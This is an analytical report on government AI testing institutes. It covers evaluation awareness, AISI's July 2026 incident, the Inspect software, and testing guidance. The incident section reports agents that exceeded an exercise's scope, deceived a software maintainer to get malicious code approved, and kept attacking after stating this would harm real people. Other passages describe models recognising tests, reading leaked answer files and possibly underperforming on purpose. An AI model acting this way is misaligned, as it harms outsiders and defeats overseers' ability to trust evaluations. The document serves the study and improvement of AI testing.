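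Testers could look separately at the runs in which the model's output did not mention that it might be in a test. But 100 runs would include only about four of these, and a model that attacks in 40% of such runs on average has a 13% chance of not attacking in any of the four. This method also fails if the model recognises the test but its output doesn't show this.

A model can consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not show how often awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's stricter measure counts only cases where signs of awareness inside the model appear to shape a real choice. By that measure, cheema reports, awareness affected 43% of the transcripts in Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how much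 the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Awareness of being tested also makes bad results harder to interpret. A model may attack targets because it believes they are simulated and nobody can be hurt, and it might leave real people alone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, nevertheless advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence. Some models say they are in a simulation even when they are in real use, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are simulated could still harm real people.

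It is hard to keep a capable agent from learning where it is running. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

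Test awareness has less effect on AISI's capability tests, because recognising a test does not help a model break into a network. A model could still do badly on purpose, and AISI has studied ways to detect that. Test awareness affects developers' tests of behaviour as much as AISI's, so it weakens confidence in all such tests. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. That was sensible, but it left AISI with no results from those experiments for a leading model.

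### Agents that acted on real people

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The system was running a hacking exercise on two simulated networks, one new and one already in use. Seven models had attempted it in a total of 122 runs. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

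AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions were concentrated in a few runs, so they were not 19 separate incidents. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used deception to get it approved. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

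No agent broke out of its sandbox. As usual, AISI had given the agents internet access, in this case so they could download tools, and had kept the developers' hacking filters off. It described both choices as common in frontier testing.

AISI attributes the agents' unsanctioned actions partly to their persistence on a hard task. In some runs, AISI's instructions made the task harder by mistakenly prohibiting the intended route. Mythos 5 tried that route in seven of the 10 runs where it received these instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The mistake doesn't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the internet in this way, because it was unclear whether models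 with alignment training needed such instructions.

The institute also accepted blame for its decision to allow open internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring raised the alarm. Staff then stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

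### Would clearer instructions have helped?

AISI later investigated whether Mythos 5 had believed that its target was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues took the model's summary of its work from just before a key step and added evidence that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. In a separate condition, they asked the model direct questions about the situation.

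After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that continuing the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

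These results make it less convincing to blame the model's behavior on the faulty instructions, but the test design was still at fault. An instruction that fails in 12% of samples is useful as one precaution among several but unsafe as the only one. The researchers put the prohibition in the model's summary of its own work, so an instruction from the user might have been more effective. As in the cheating study, where self-reports were unreliable, the models' words didn't match their actions, but here the models gave the right answer and acted against it.

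AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum, they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the comparison and that newer models behaved much better, but they differed on why. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were being careful because they had recognised a test. In the experiments that replayed the incident, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not attack, but its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The better behaviour may therefore be partly an effect of being tested, and these experiments cannot show how much.

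### The pause and the changes

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It committed to three changes before resuming them:

- **Internet access:** staff must justify giving an agent access to the internet, where previously they allowed it by default in these tests.
- **Monitoring:** new systems watch an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
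- **Test design:** staff assume that a capable model may try to exceed its limits, restrict in advance what it could do, and check that the intended solution works.

On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most evaluations. It called this the first phase of the work. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

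AISI kept testing new models during the pause. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside a hacking exercise, using a language model to simulate everything the agent encountered so that no action could reach a real system. GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Full simulation removes the danger to outsiders, but it may also make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested, which can make the results harder to interpret.

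### A failed tester or a good example?

One reading of the incident, supported by a good deal of evidence, is that AISI lacked the operational competence to run tests this dangerous. The case in the July cheating study had already involved an impossible task, a persistent model and code running on an outside service. AISI responded by strengthening its own systems, but the next agents to misbehave targeted people outside them. AISI could also have restricted internet access, since it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Instead, it relied on detection after the fact, an approach that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said "will not be enough", as quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

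This reading is weaker when AISI is compared with other testers. AISI's September post cites similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Those tests were connected to the internet by accident, and the models had been told they had no access (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). AISI at least knew that its agents were online, although this also gave it more reason to watch them. The security expert Bruce Schneier directed his criticism at the companies, and OpenAI in particular, saying they needed to "step up their game" on security (*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

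AISI's response can also be read as setting a standard for reporting such failures, although OpenAI had already disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July and Anthropic had done so on 30 July. AISI published its account and a technical report a week after detecting the incident. It admitted its own misjudgement, worked with GitHub to notify the users whom the agents had contacted, and reported back on its promises two months later. It also gave its transcripts to Anthropic and to METR, which agreed to review them independently. The steps it took beyond admitting the failure are worth copying.

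Both readings are largely right, since an organisation can run a test badly and report it well. Other testers have reason to copy AISI's reporting and its revised controls, and to avoid the set-up it used in July. Developers kept working with AISI. OpenAI provided pre-release models in September and November. But Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, the first time it had left AISI out of pre-release testing (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The timing alone does not show that the incident was the reason. By October, AISI's researchers were running Mythos 5.1 with its hacking filters off and with full access to its reasoning, which suggests that Anthropic had not lost confidence in AISI's ability to handle its models.

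There is less evidence that AISI's disclosure changed what others do. Anthropic said in August that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about testing agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That summer, Anthropic also widened its own search for incidents from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million, but it attributes this to a fourth incident of its own, which it discovered while collecting transcripts for METR. METR also investigated OpenAI's incident in August. Outside review of testing accidents therefore became more common within a few weeks, but AISI was one of several organisations behind the change.

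The Australian government guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, is the closest match to AISI's lessons. It covers tests in which agents have access to tools or networks, or in which testers have turned off a model's safeguards. It tells organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, to rehearse emergency shutdowns, and not to rely solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards. AISI and its Australian counterpart had agreed in May to collaborate on good practice in evaluation, so the guidance could reflect AISI's experience, but the same lessons could also have come from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

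## Inspect, the shared testing software

Organisations that test AI models need software that gives a model its tasks, runs the code it writes, marks its answers and keeps a record. AISI built its own, called Inspect, and lets anyone use or change it for free. Other organisations' use of Inspect is unusually good evidence of AISI's influence. Two organisations can invent the same testing method independently, but any organisation that runs Inspect must have got it from AISI, directly or through somebody else.

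### The parts of an evaluation

In the software's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an evaluation has three main parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

The dataset is a table of samples, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer or guidance for grading). The solver produces an answer to each input. The simplest solver sends the prompt to the model once and collects the reply. The most elaborate is an agent, which reasons, uses a tool, looks at the result and repeats this until it submits an answer. The scorer evaluates the answer by matching text, asking a language model to grade it, or using a method the tester has written.

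Agents also need tools and somewhere safe to use them. In Inspect, a tool is a function that the model can call, for example to run a command, edit a file or search the web. Commands run inside a sandbox, which isolates code written by the model from the rest of the tester's system. The sandbox can be a small container on a laptop or part of a large computing cluster. Inspect logs each step of the evaluation as it happens.

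Testers can replace one part of a test and keep the rest. For example, they can give the same dataset to a better agent, or change one setting to switch between models from more than 20 providers. Inspect can also run other organisations' agents, including coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

### An example with three tasks

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can answer questions about files. The dataset has three samples, and for each one Inspect copies a short file into a sandbox. The solver is Inspect's standard agent, with a tool for running commands and a limit of 30 messages. The scorer marks an answer correct if it contains the target text.

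| Question | Target | Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many orders in the sales file came from Leeds? | 17 | 17 | Correct |
| What is the date of the next meeting in the minutes? | 14 May | May 14 | Incorrect |
| The recipe uses 300 g of flour for 4 people. How many grams are needed for 10? | 750 | 750 | Correct |

Inspect reports an accuracy of 67%, but two problems are visible in the log. The model found the right meeting date but wrote it in a different order, so the text did not match the expected answer. On the recipe question, the tester had accidentally left a list of answers in the sandbox, and the model opened it instead of doing the calculation.

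The tester can find both problems because the log contains much more than the score. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, the log holds the model's name, the solver and its settings, the number of tokens used, any errors and the overall results. For each sample, it also holds the input, target, output and score, and the messages and tool calls that led to the answer.

The tester corrects the meeting date by changing the score and entering a name and a reason. Inspect keeps the original score in the log's history and recalculates the accuracy, which rises to 100%.

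The recipe question is harder because the model gave the right answer without showing the ability the tester wanted to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log* lists one command that leaves a sample out of the results and another that scores it as an empty attempt. Leaving the recipe question out gives a score of two out of two, or 100%, while treating it as an empty attempt gives two out of three, or 67%. The tester has to choose between them and should publish the reason.

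Mistakes like the one in the recipe question also happen in serious tests. In a challenge from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag hacking tasks, CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left within their reach.

### What a second team can check

A second team can audit a test from its log alone. The team can read what the model did, check whether the scorer was fair and look for cheating, without paying to run the model again or asking the developer for access. To rerun the test, the team also needs the code, the dataset and access to the model. Inspect can export a run's settings from its log, so the team doesn't have to reconstruct them from a published description.

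METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (August 2024) describes how Inspect differed from METR's own tool, Vivaria. Vivaria users worked together on a central server, whereas Inspect users shared log files in a standard format, which they could send to anyone, with or without server access.

A standard format also makes it practical to search many records. The 6,390 transcripts in AISI's study came from nine models that each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times, all in Inspect. CAISI had too many transcripts for its staff to read, so it built a review system using Inspect. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several language models read each transcript along with a list of known ways to cheat on that test. Each model rated its confidence that cheating had occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5.

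AISI and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes evaluation software, then built a free transcript analysis tool called Inspect Scout. CAISI advised on features based on its own needs (CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*). AISI and CAISI also wrote a paper with other evaluators on how to build and check such tools. Shared software therefore let the two institutes exchange methods as well as results.

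Even with the log, a second run may not match the first, because models can answer the same question differently and a developer can change or withdraw a model. By default, Inspect saves the complete raw exchange with a model only for the first few calls and for errors, although a tester can choose to save every one. Retrying a run from its log is also a security risk because it executes code that the log names, so AISI tells users to retry only logs they trust.

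Publishing a log would also reveal the test questions, some of which an institute has to keep secret. The common format is therefore most useful between organisations that already trust each other, and the public may still have to rely on a summary.

### From release to playbook

JJ Allaire led the development of Inspect as an engineer at AISI. Allaire's background was in data analysis software, including RStudio, a program for statistical work, and Quarto, a publishing system. Posit, the company that makes both, lists Allaire as its founder and executive chairman in its profile *JJ Allaire*.

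Influence was one of the project's aims. Allaire (2024) argued in *Case Study* that opening the code would build trust, because independent researchers could examine the institute's methods, and would make AISI a "thought leader" whose work influenced others' standards and practices. The licence allows anyone to use and modify the code, including commercially.

AISI released Inspect on 10 May 2024, after the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave permission. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) called it the first safety testing platform led by a state-backed body to be released for wider use. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, credited open-source AI projects such as Pythia and OLMo as inspirations. In AISI's progress report that month, he argued that open source could help companies, universities and governments coordinate across borders.

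Inspect gave testers software for running tests, but they still had to write their own tests or adapt existing ones. In November 2024, AISI, the Vector Institute in Canada and a team at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact launched Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests. Arcadia has maintained it under contract to AISI since January 2025. The collection had more than 90 tests in September 2025 (Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*) and more than 200 in 2026. AISI lists itself as the author of the latest release, which came out on 23 November (UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026)).

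Volunteers supply some of the tests. One converted MACHIAVELLI, which measures how often an agent acts unethically while pursuing a goal, for Inspect. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* explains that such a test is most useful if people run it on each new generation of models, which they are more likely to do if it is easy to use.

In June 2026, AISI published a broader guide to the systems around Inspect, which most testing teams had been building from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes five layers:

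- **Evaluate:** a framework for writing tests that others can repeat and for comparing models from different providers.
- **Isolate:** ways to contain a test, with stricter measures for riskier work.
- **Connect:** a system between researchers and model providers that keeps a record of calls and controls costs.
- **Run:** the platform where researchers work, with its machines, data and computing power.
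- **Scale:** methods for running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

A researcher can adopt one layer, while a government can use all five as a design for its own testing platform, which AISI calls "building their own AISI". AISI publishes the code for a layer where it can, but for some layers it provides only explanations.

Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, which now develops Inspect jointly with AISI, so the software no longer depends entirely on the institute that created it.

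### Who uses it

The best evidence of adoption comes from users who describe what they did and why. A download can mean that someone tried the software once, and AISI's count of more than 240 contributors includes anyone who helped with the code. Other websites' lists of well-known users are even weaker evidence unless the organisations confirm them.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, gave the fullest account. It had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework. After trying Inspect for three months, it announced in November 2024 that it would stop using its own framework for new tests. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also sets out the arguments against switching. Apollo would lose some control over design, wait longer for new features and spend weeks converting old tests. Its own framework was also stricter about catching a common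 type of programming error.

Apollo switched because Inspect already did what Apollo needed and would probably gain features that Apollo would take months to build. Sharing tests with partners had also been "quite painful" when each organisation used a different framework. Apollo was also impressed by the support from Allaire's team, which often answered difficult questions within minutes or hours and had many requested features ready the next morning.

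METR similarly began moving its work to Inspect. In its 2024 comparison, it had already been considering turning Vivaria into a tool for managing many copies of Inspect. According to METR's *Vivaria*, it later reduced development of new Vivaria features and recommended Inspect for new projects. METR then built a cloud platform, described in METR's *Hawk*, that runs Inspect evaluations on a large scale. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of METR's technical staff, called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations in a statement that AISI published with the playbook.

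CAISI is the clearest case of a government body adopting Inspect. In late 2025, months after the Trump administration had renamed the centre and changed its priorities, CAISI described Inspect as the framework it uses to run evaluations. A member of AISI's staff said that CAISI had based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. AISI reports that other government institutions use Inspect and its sandboxing tools, but does not name them.

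Inspect's influence is less well established among companies that train frontier models than among independent testers and governments. Anthropic created Petri, a set of tests for behaviour such as deception, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, where Petri joined Inspect and Scout. The handover shows that Anthropic was willing to have its own testing tool developed alongside Inspect, but not that it runs its main capability tests on Inspect.

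Apollo and METR were experienced evaluators before they switched to Inspect, so their adoption of it does not mean that it caused their testing. Inspect made it easier for them to share work and saved them from maintaining their own software. It may have had a greater effect on small organisations, which might otherwise have had no practical way to run agent tests.

### Alternatives to Inspect

Inspect has many competitors. Researchers often call this kind of software an evaluation harness. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 harnesses across several areas of machine learning. At least 500 users had bookmarked each one on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The best known include LM Eval and HELM, which offer standard ways to run many benchmarks on language models.

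The harness in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), another testing framework, accepts any agent with a simple Python interface and runs it on tests ranging from web navigation to writing code. Like Inspect, it separates the agent from the test and can isolate the work in containers. It also tracks the cost of each run automatically, so researchers can compare the cost of two agents that reach the same score.

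Vivaria was Inspect's closest rival at first and was ahead in some ways. In August 2024 it already let a person approve an agent's actions in advance and limit how many tokens the agent used. METR noted that Inspect was due to get both features soon. Inspect was better suited to simple question sets and to sharing results. METR's later move to Inspect is strong evidence that Inspect could compete with a specialist tool, because METR knew Vivaria better than anyone.

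Competing formats can also coexist. *Evals*, the UK AI Security Institute's catalogue of tests for Inspect, includes some that run through a connection to Harbor, another agent testing framework. Among them are 225 programming exercises from the Aider Polyglot test. Testers can therefore use Inspect even if others don't, which makes the software more useful but reduces the pressure on others to switch.

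Maintaining any harness takes a lot of work. Zhao and colleagues classified 16,560 problems and requests that users had reported. Of these, 41.4% concerned the stage at which a harness connects to models, datasets and automated graders, while only 8.3% concerned errors in scoring. The connections can break when another organisation changes its service. This maintenance work helps explain why organisations with their own software were willing to give it up.

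Sharing software can also spread errors. If several institutes use the same faulty test, they may all get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation. Arcadia reported in 2025 that some tests in Inspect Evals had errors that made them crash, and that others failed without warning because of badly configured tools or undetected cheating. Users had to check a test themselves before they could trust it, so sharing saved them less time. Arcadia was asking for money to fix these problems, so it had a reason to emphasise them, but it based its account on detailed feedback from staff at AISI and CAISI.

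### What the software does not decide

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between benchmarks, which define what to measure, and harnesses, which measure it. Inspect is mainly a harness. Inspect Evals adds many benchmarks, but testers still have to make most of the difficult decisions.

| Part | What Inspect provides | What the tester decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A standard layout for tasks and answers | Which risks to test |
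| Solver | Agents, tools and limits | How much effort to put into elicitation |
| Sandbox | Isolation from the tester's computers | Whether the agent can use the internet |
| Scorer | Text matching, model grading and standard errors | What counts as success, and what score is too high |
| Log | A detailed record of the run and any edits | Who reads it and who else can see it |

These decisions can matter more than the choice of software. Raising the token limit greatly changed AISI's estimates of models' hacking ability. Inspect lets testers set the limit, but they have to work out the right one themselves. The sandbox did not prevent the July 2026 incident, because AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet. AISI publishes its advice on elicitation and automated grading separately from the software, in its *Science of Evaluations* series.

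AI models with almost identical test scores can need quite different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, tested agents on questions about patient records, such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For the combined system of agent and human reviewer to reach 76% reliability, a person would have to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. The researchers chose the 76% target themselves. Somebody likewise has to decide what level of a dangerous ability is unacceptable, whichever testing framework is used.

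Inspect may still influence testing through its examples and default settings. Its examples show how to report a standard error with a score, and beginners who copy them will do the same. Only 22.8% of the harnesses that Zhao and colleagues studied could measure the uncertainty of a score. Defaults can also spread questionable habits. When a language model grades answers in Inspect, the model being tested does the grading unless the tester chooses another. This is convenient for a first trial, but a careful tester would usually want a different grader or a comparison with human grades.

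### Why testers adopted it

Inspect could spread without legal power or developers' approval because anyone could download it and use it on publicly available or open-weight models. An institute still needs access to an unreleased model to test it with Inspect, but access does not explain why Apollo or METR chose the software.

The staff explanation fits better, though the relevant expertise was in building software for other researchers. Apollo trusted the people who wrote Inspect and expected them to maintain it for at least a few years. The engineer who led the work was known for statistical tools rather than for training frontier models. For this part of AISI's work, hiring someone from outside the AI companies was enough to produce software that experienced evaluators preferred to their own tools.

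The state paid for much of the work. AISI employed Allaire, and it contracted Arcadia to maintain Inspect Evals. By autumn 2025, Arcadia valued the work it had delivered at about £110,000 and expected another £53,000 for September to November. At that rate, a full year would cost about £210,000, or roughly 0.3% of AISI's current annual funding. These figures cover only Inspect Evals, the collection of tests, so Inspect as a whole must have cost more.

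In 2025, Arcadia asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff but received enough for 1.2. It then sought $50,000 from private donors and raised the full amount. Donors could therefore replace some of the state's money once the project had proved useful, but they might not have paid for the first version before anyone was using it.

AISI's name may also have helped, although Apollo did not list the software's government origin among its reasons. A common format becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so each organisation wants to choose the one that others will choose. Apollo called Inspect the "obvious candidate" for a common format and noted that many independent researchers already used it by default. Backing from a well-known government institute could have helped people settle on Inspect early. It could also have reassured other governments, which may be more comfortable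 with software from an ally than from a company they are supposed to test.

A simpler explanation for Inspect's popularity is that people use good free software whoever makes it. Apollo's account largely supports this, since it describes a long trial, specific features and quick support. Researchers adopt tools from universities, companies and volunteers for the same reasons. If this is the whole explanation, Inspect's popularity is evidence that AISI was good at making software, but not that testers defer to the institute on anything else.

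Vivaria was also free, open to everyone and made by a respected evaluator, METR, but that was not enough, and METR reduced its development to build on Inspect. Free software needs people to answer questions and repair its connections to other software for years, and organisations with other work may not want to pay for that. State funding let AISI do this without charging users or needing to profit from the software. A rich charity or an AI company could have done the same, so reliable money mattered more here than the state's power to make rules.

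An AI company might have found it harder to win trust. Anthropic said it gave Petri to Meridian Labs to make the tool independent of any AI developer, so that others would see its results as neutral. If Anthropic is right, AISI had an advantage in making shared testing software because it had no models of its own to promote. Meridian, which is not part of a government, has the same advantage.

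## How testing practice became written guidance and law

Inspect spread because it reduced its users' work. Written guidance usually adds work, such as fuller records or more test runs, so evaluators need another reason to follow it. They may trust the people who wrote it, expect customers to ask about it, or have a legal duty that it helps them meet. The institutes have written much of the guidance that other testers now cite. The institutes' part in companies' commitments and in legislation is smaller and harder to trace.

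### NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics

CAISI's guidance appears mostly in NIST's AI 800 series. Under its original name, the centre began with guidelines for developers on managing the risk of misuse, releasing a second public draft in January 2025. Since the centre was renamed that June, the series has dealt mainly with measurement.

Other institutes rely most on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can grade. It covers the choice of benchmark, the test procedure and the code. The Network later adopted its three aims for the procedure: results should be comparable between models, test conditions should resemble real use, and the cost should be proportionate to what the test can reveal. These aims often conflict. Realistic conversations are harder to repeat identically for ten models, and running enough of them to get a precise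 result costs more.

According to NIST, a companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse their results. For example, a tester who treats repeated runs of the same tasks as independent is already assuming a model, probably a wrong one, and stating that assumption lets readers challenge it.

Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026) wrote the next document in the series, AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after release. They drew on workshops with practitioners and a review of published research, and concluded that good practice, validated methods and even common terms were still at an early stage. Their document is closer to a survey of problems than a set of instructions. In autumn 2026, after that summer's accidents at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the centre also published practices for preparing for and responding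 to incidents during training and evaluation.

NIST would probably have written something about testing AI even without a dedicated centre. It published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, ten months before the government announced the US AI Safety Institute. The benchmarks came mostly from universities and companies, and the statistics are much older than AI. CAISI's advice on cheating is more likely to be new, because its staff found the examples in their own transcripts. A standards body that ran no tests of AI agents would have had to learn about the problem from others.

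### How the Network agreed on its guidance

The Network's members ran joint tests before they wrote joint guidance. Their third joint exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and institutes from Japan, South Korea and Canada also took part. They found that small changes in method could alter the outcome, which gave them a practical reason to agree on methods.

The members' directors met in San Diego in December 2025. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, they talked at length about what makes a good evaluation. In February 2026 the Network published the points members agreed on and the questions they left open. Members met again in Seoul in July, alongside a large machine learning conference, as the Network completed its first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language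 Models* (2026).

The guidance is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not make, and it assumes that they will use existing tests. An evaluator first writes down why the test is needed and exactly what ability it should measure, then finds a benchmark that measures it. A benchmark is no use for comparing leading models if they all get nearly full marks, and its scores may be too high if its questions have appeared in training data.

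Evaluators comparing models should use the same scoring rules and graders for all of them, but not necessarily the same prompts. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that suits one model and confuses another makes the comparison misleading. Using the same prompt is appropriate if the aim is to see which model responds best to it.

The most specific advice concerns elicitation. Like AISI, the Network wants evaluators to use separate questions for tuning and for the final score, and it considers failing to do so one of the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests three sets:

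- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 questions, for seeing how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished.

Splitting a benchmark this way makes the final score less precise. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and the evaluator uses 5 for exploration, 145 for tuning and 50 for the final score. If the model gets 60% on those 50, the 95% interval is about 46–74%. The same score on all 200 questions would have given an interval of about 53–67%, but tuning on them would have made the score too high. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, since the evaluator mainly needs enough questions for exploration and tuning. An evaluator with 10,000 questions could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the final score.

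Evaluators should also keep complete logs, including those of any language model that graded the answers, and record the model version, provider and settings. The provider matters because two companies can host the same model with different abilities. One might limit how much text it can handle, or store its parameters less precisely to save money. The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty set-up, but it makes the developer's figures a reference point for the people who are supposed to check them. An evaluator who finds a lower score should question the developer's figure as readily as the hosting.

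The advice on cheating and test awareness closely follows the institutes' own experience. Evaluators should turn off internet access where the test doesn't need it, and they can use language models to search transcripts for cheating. If a model states that it may be in a test, evaluators should report this with the score. The Network calls measuring unstated awareness an open problem.

The main text's citations give some idea of whose methods it reflects:

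| Member | Methods and sources in the guidance |
|---|---|
| United States | AI 800-2, which underlies most sections, and CAISI's work on cheating |
| United Kingdom | AISI's three-way division of test questions, its grading guides for long answers, its findings on computing budgets, and Inspect |
| UK and US together | A joint paper on analysing logs |
| Singapore | A guide to testing applications, used for advice on metrics, repeated trials and automated graders, and the testing software Moonshot |
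| European Union | The validity requirements in its code of practice, mentioned in a footnote |
| Japan, South Korea, Canada | No document cited |

Citations don't capture all influence, because officials can shape a text in meetings without having written anything for it to cite. Still, the written methods come mostly from the US and the UK, with a substantial contribution from Singapore.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a series of companion articles by other members. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold dangerous material such as questions about weapons or working methods for defeating safeguards. Singapore's article covered testing a whole application in the setting where people will use it. France's institute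 advised evaluators with little money to ask first what decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision, and then to start with light tests, as in AISI's tiers of 2024.

The guidance leaves out most of what the institutes are known for. It excludes red teaming, human uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes tests of agents, although much of its advice applies to them. Of the four techniques that AISI relied on in 2024, only automated question sets are fully within its scope. It also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret a result. The Network started with automated tests, the easier part of its members' work, because new evaluators will probably run these first, and it plans to cover agents next.

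On harder topics, the Network refers readers to METR, university researchers and NIST (for agents) and to RAND (for uplift studies). The developers had also been writing their own guidance through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, before any institute existed. The Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* covers what to test, how to test it and how to analyse the results. Its later report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes how the industry tests for abilities related to weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, which are also the institutes' main subjects.

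Written guidance on testing would therefore almost certainly exist without the institutes, and much of it would give the same advice. But it would come mainly from the companies whose models need testing and from nonprofits with no official standing. The institutes added a text written for outside testers rather than developers, which ten members, including the European Union, could accept. It is uncertain whether this changes how anyone tests, since the document is five months old and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

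### Safety cases, and who led whom

The July guidance tells outsiders how to test, while the next proposals from the AI Security Institute (AISI) were for developers. In October 2026, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* argued that AI's abilities had outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk. AISI was especially concerned that risks now appear during development, before there is a finished model to test. It proposed to work with developers on better practices, which could later become the basis of formal technical standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

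Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published more strongly worded guidelines on the same stage of development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. They do not specify whether a government or the developer should impose the requirement.

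OpenAI wants this documentation to develop into safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. For example, a developer's claim that a model can't help a beginner break into a company's network depends on several smaller claims: that the developer has considered the likely routes of attack, that the test tasks were no harder than real attacks, that staff did enough elicitation, and that the model still failed. Each needs its own evidence, so a reviewer can look for the weakest and challenge it. A table of test scores doesn't show which of these assumptions the developer has checked.

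AISI had worked on this idea for two years before OpenAI published its guidelines, as the dates on AISI's list of publications show:

- August 2024: AISI announced research on safety cases for models more advanced than those of the time, covering both training and deployment.
- November 2024: it published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- February 2025: it published papers on how developers could use safety cases to put their own safety policies into practice.
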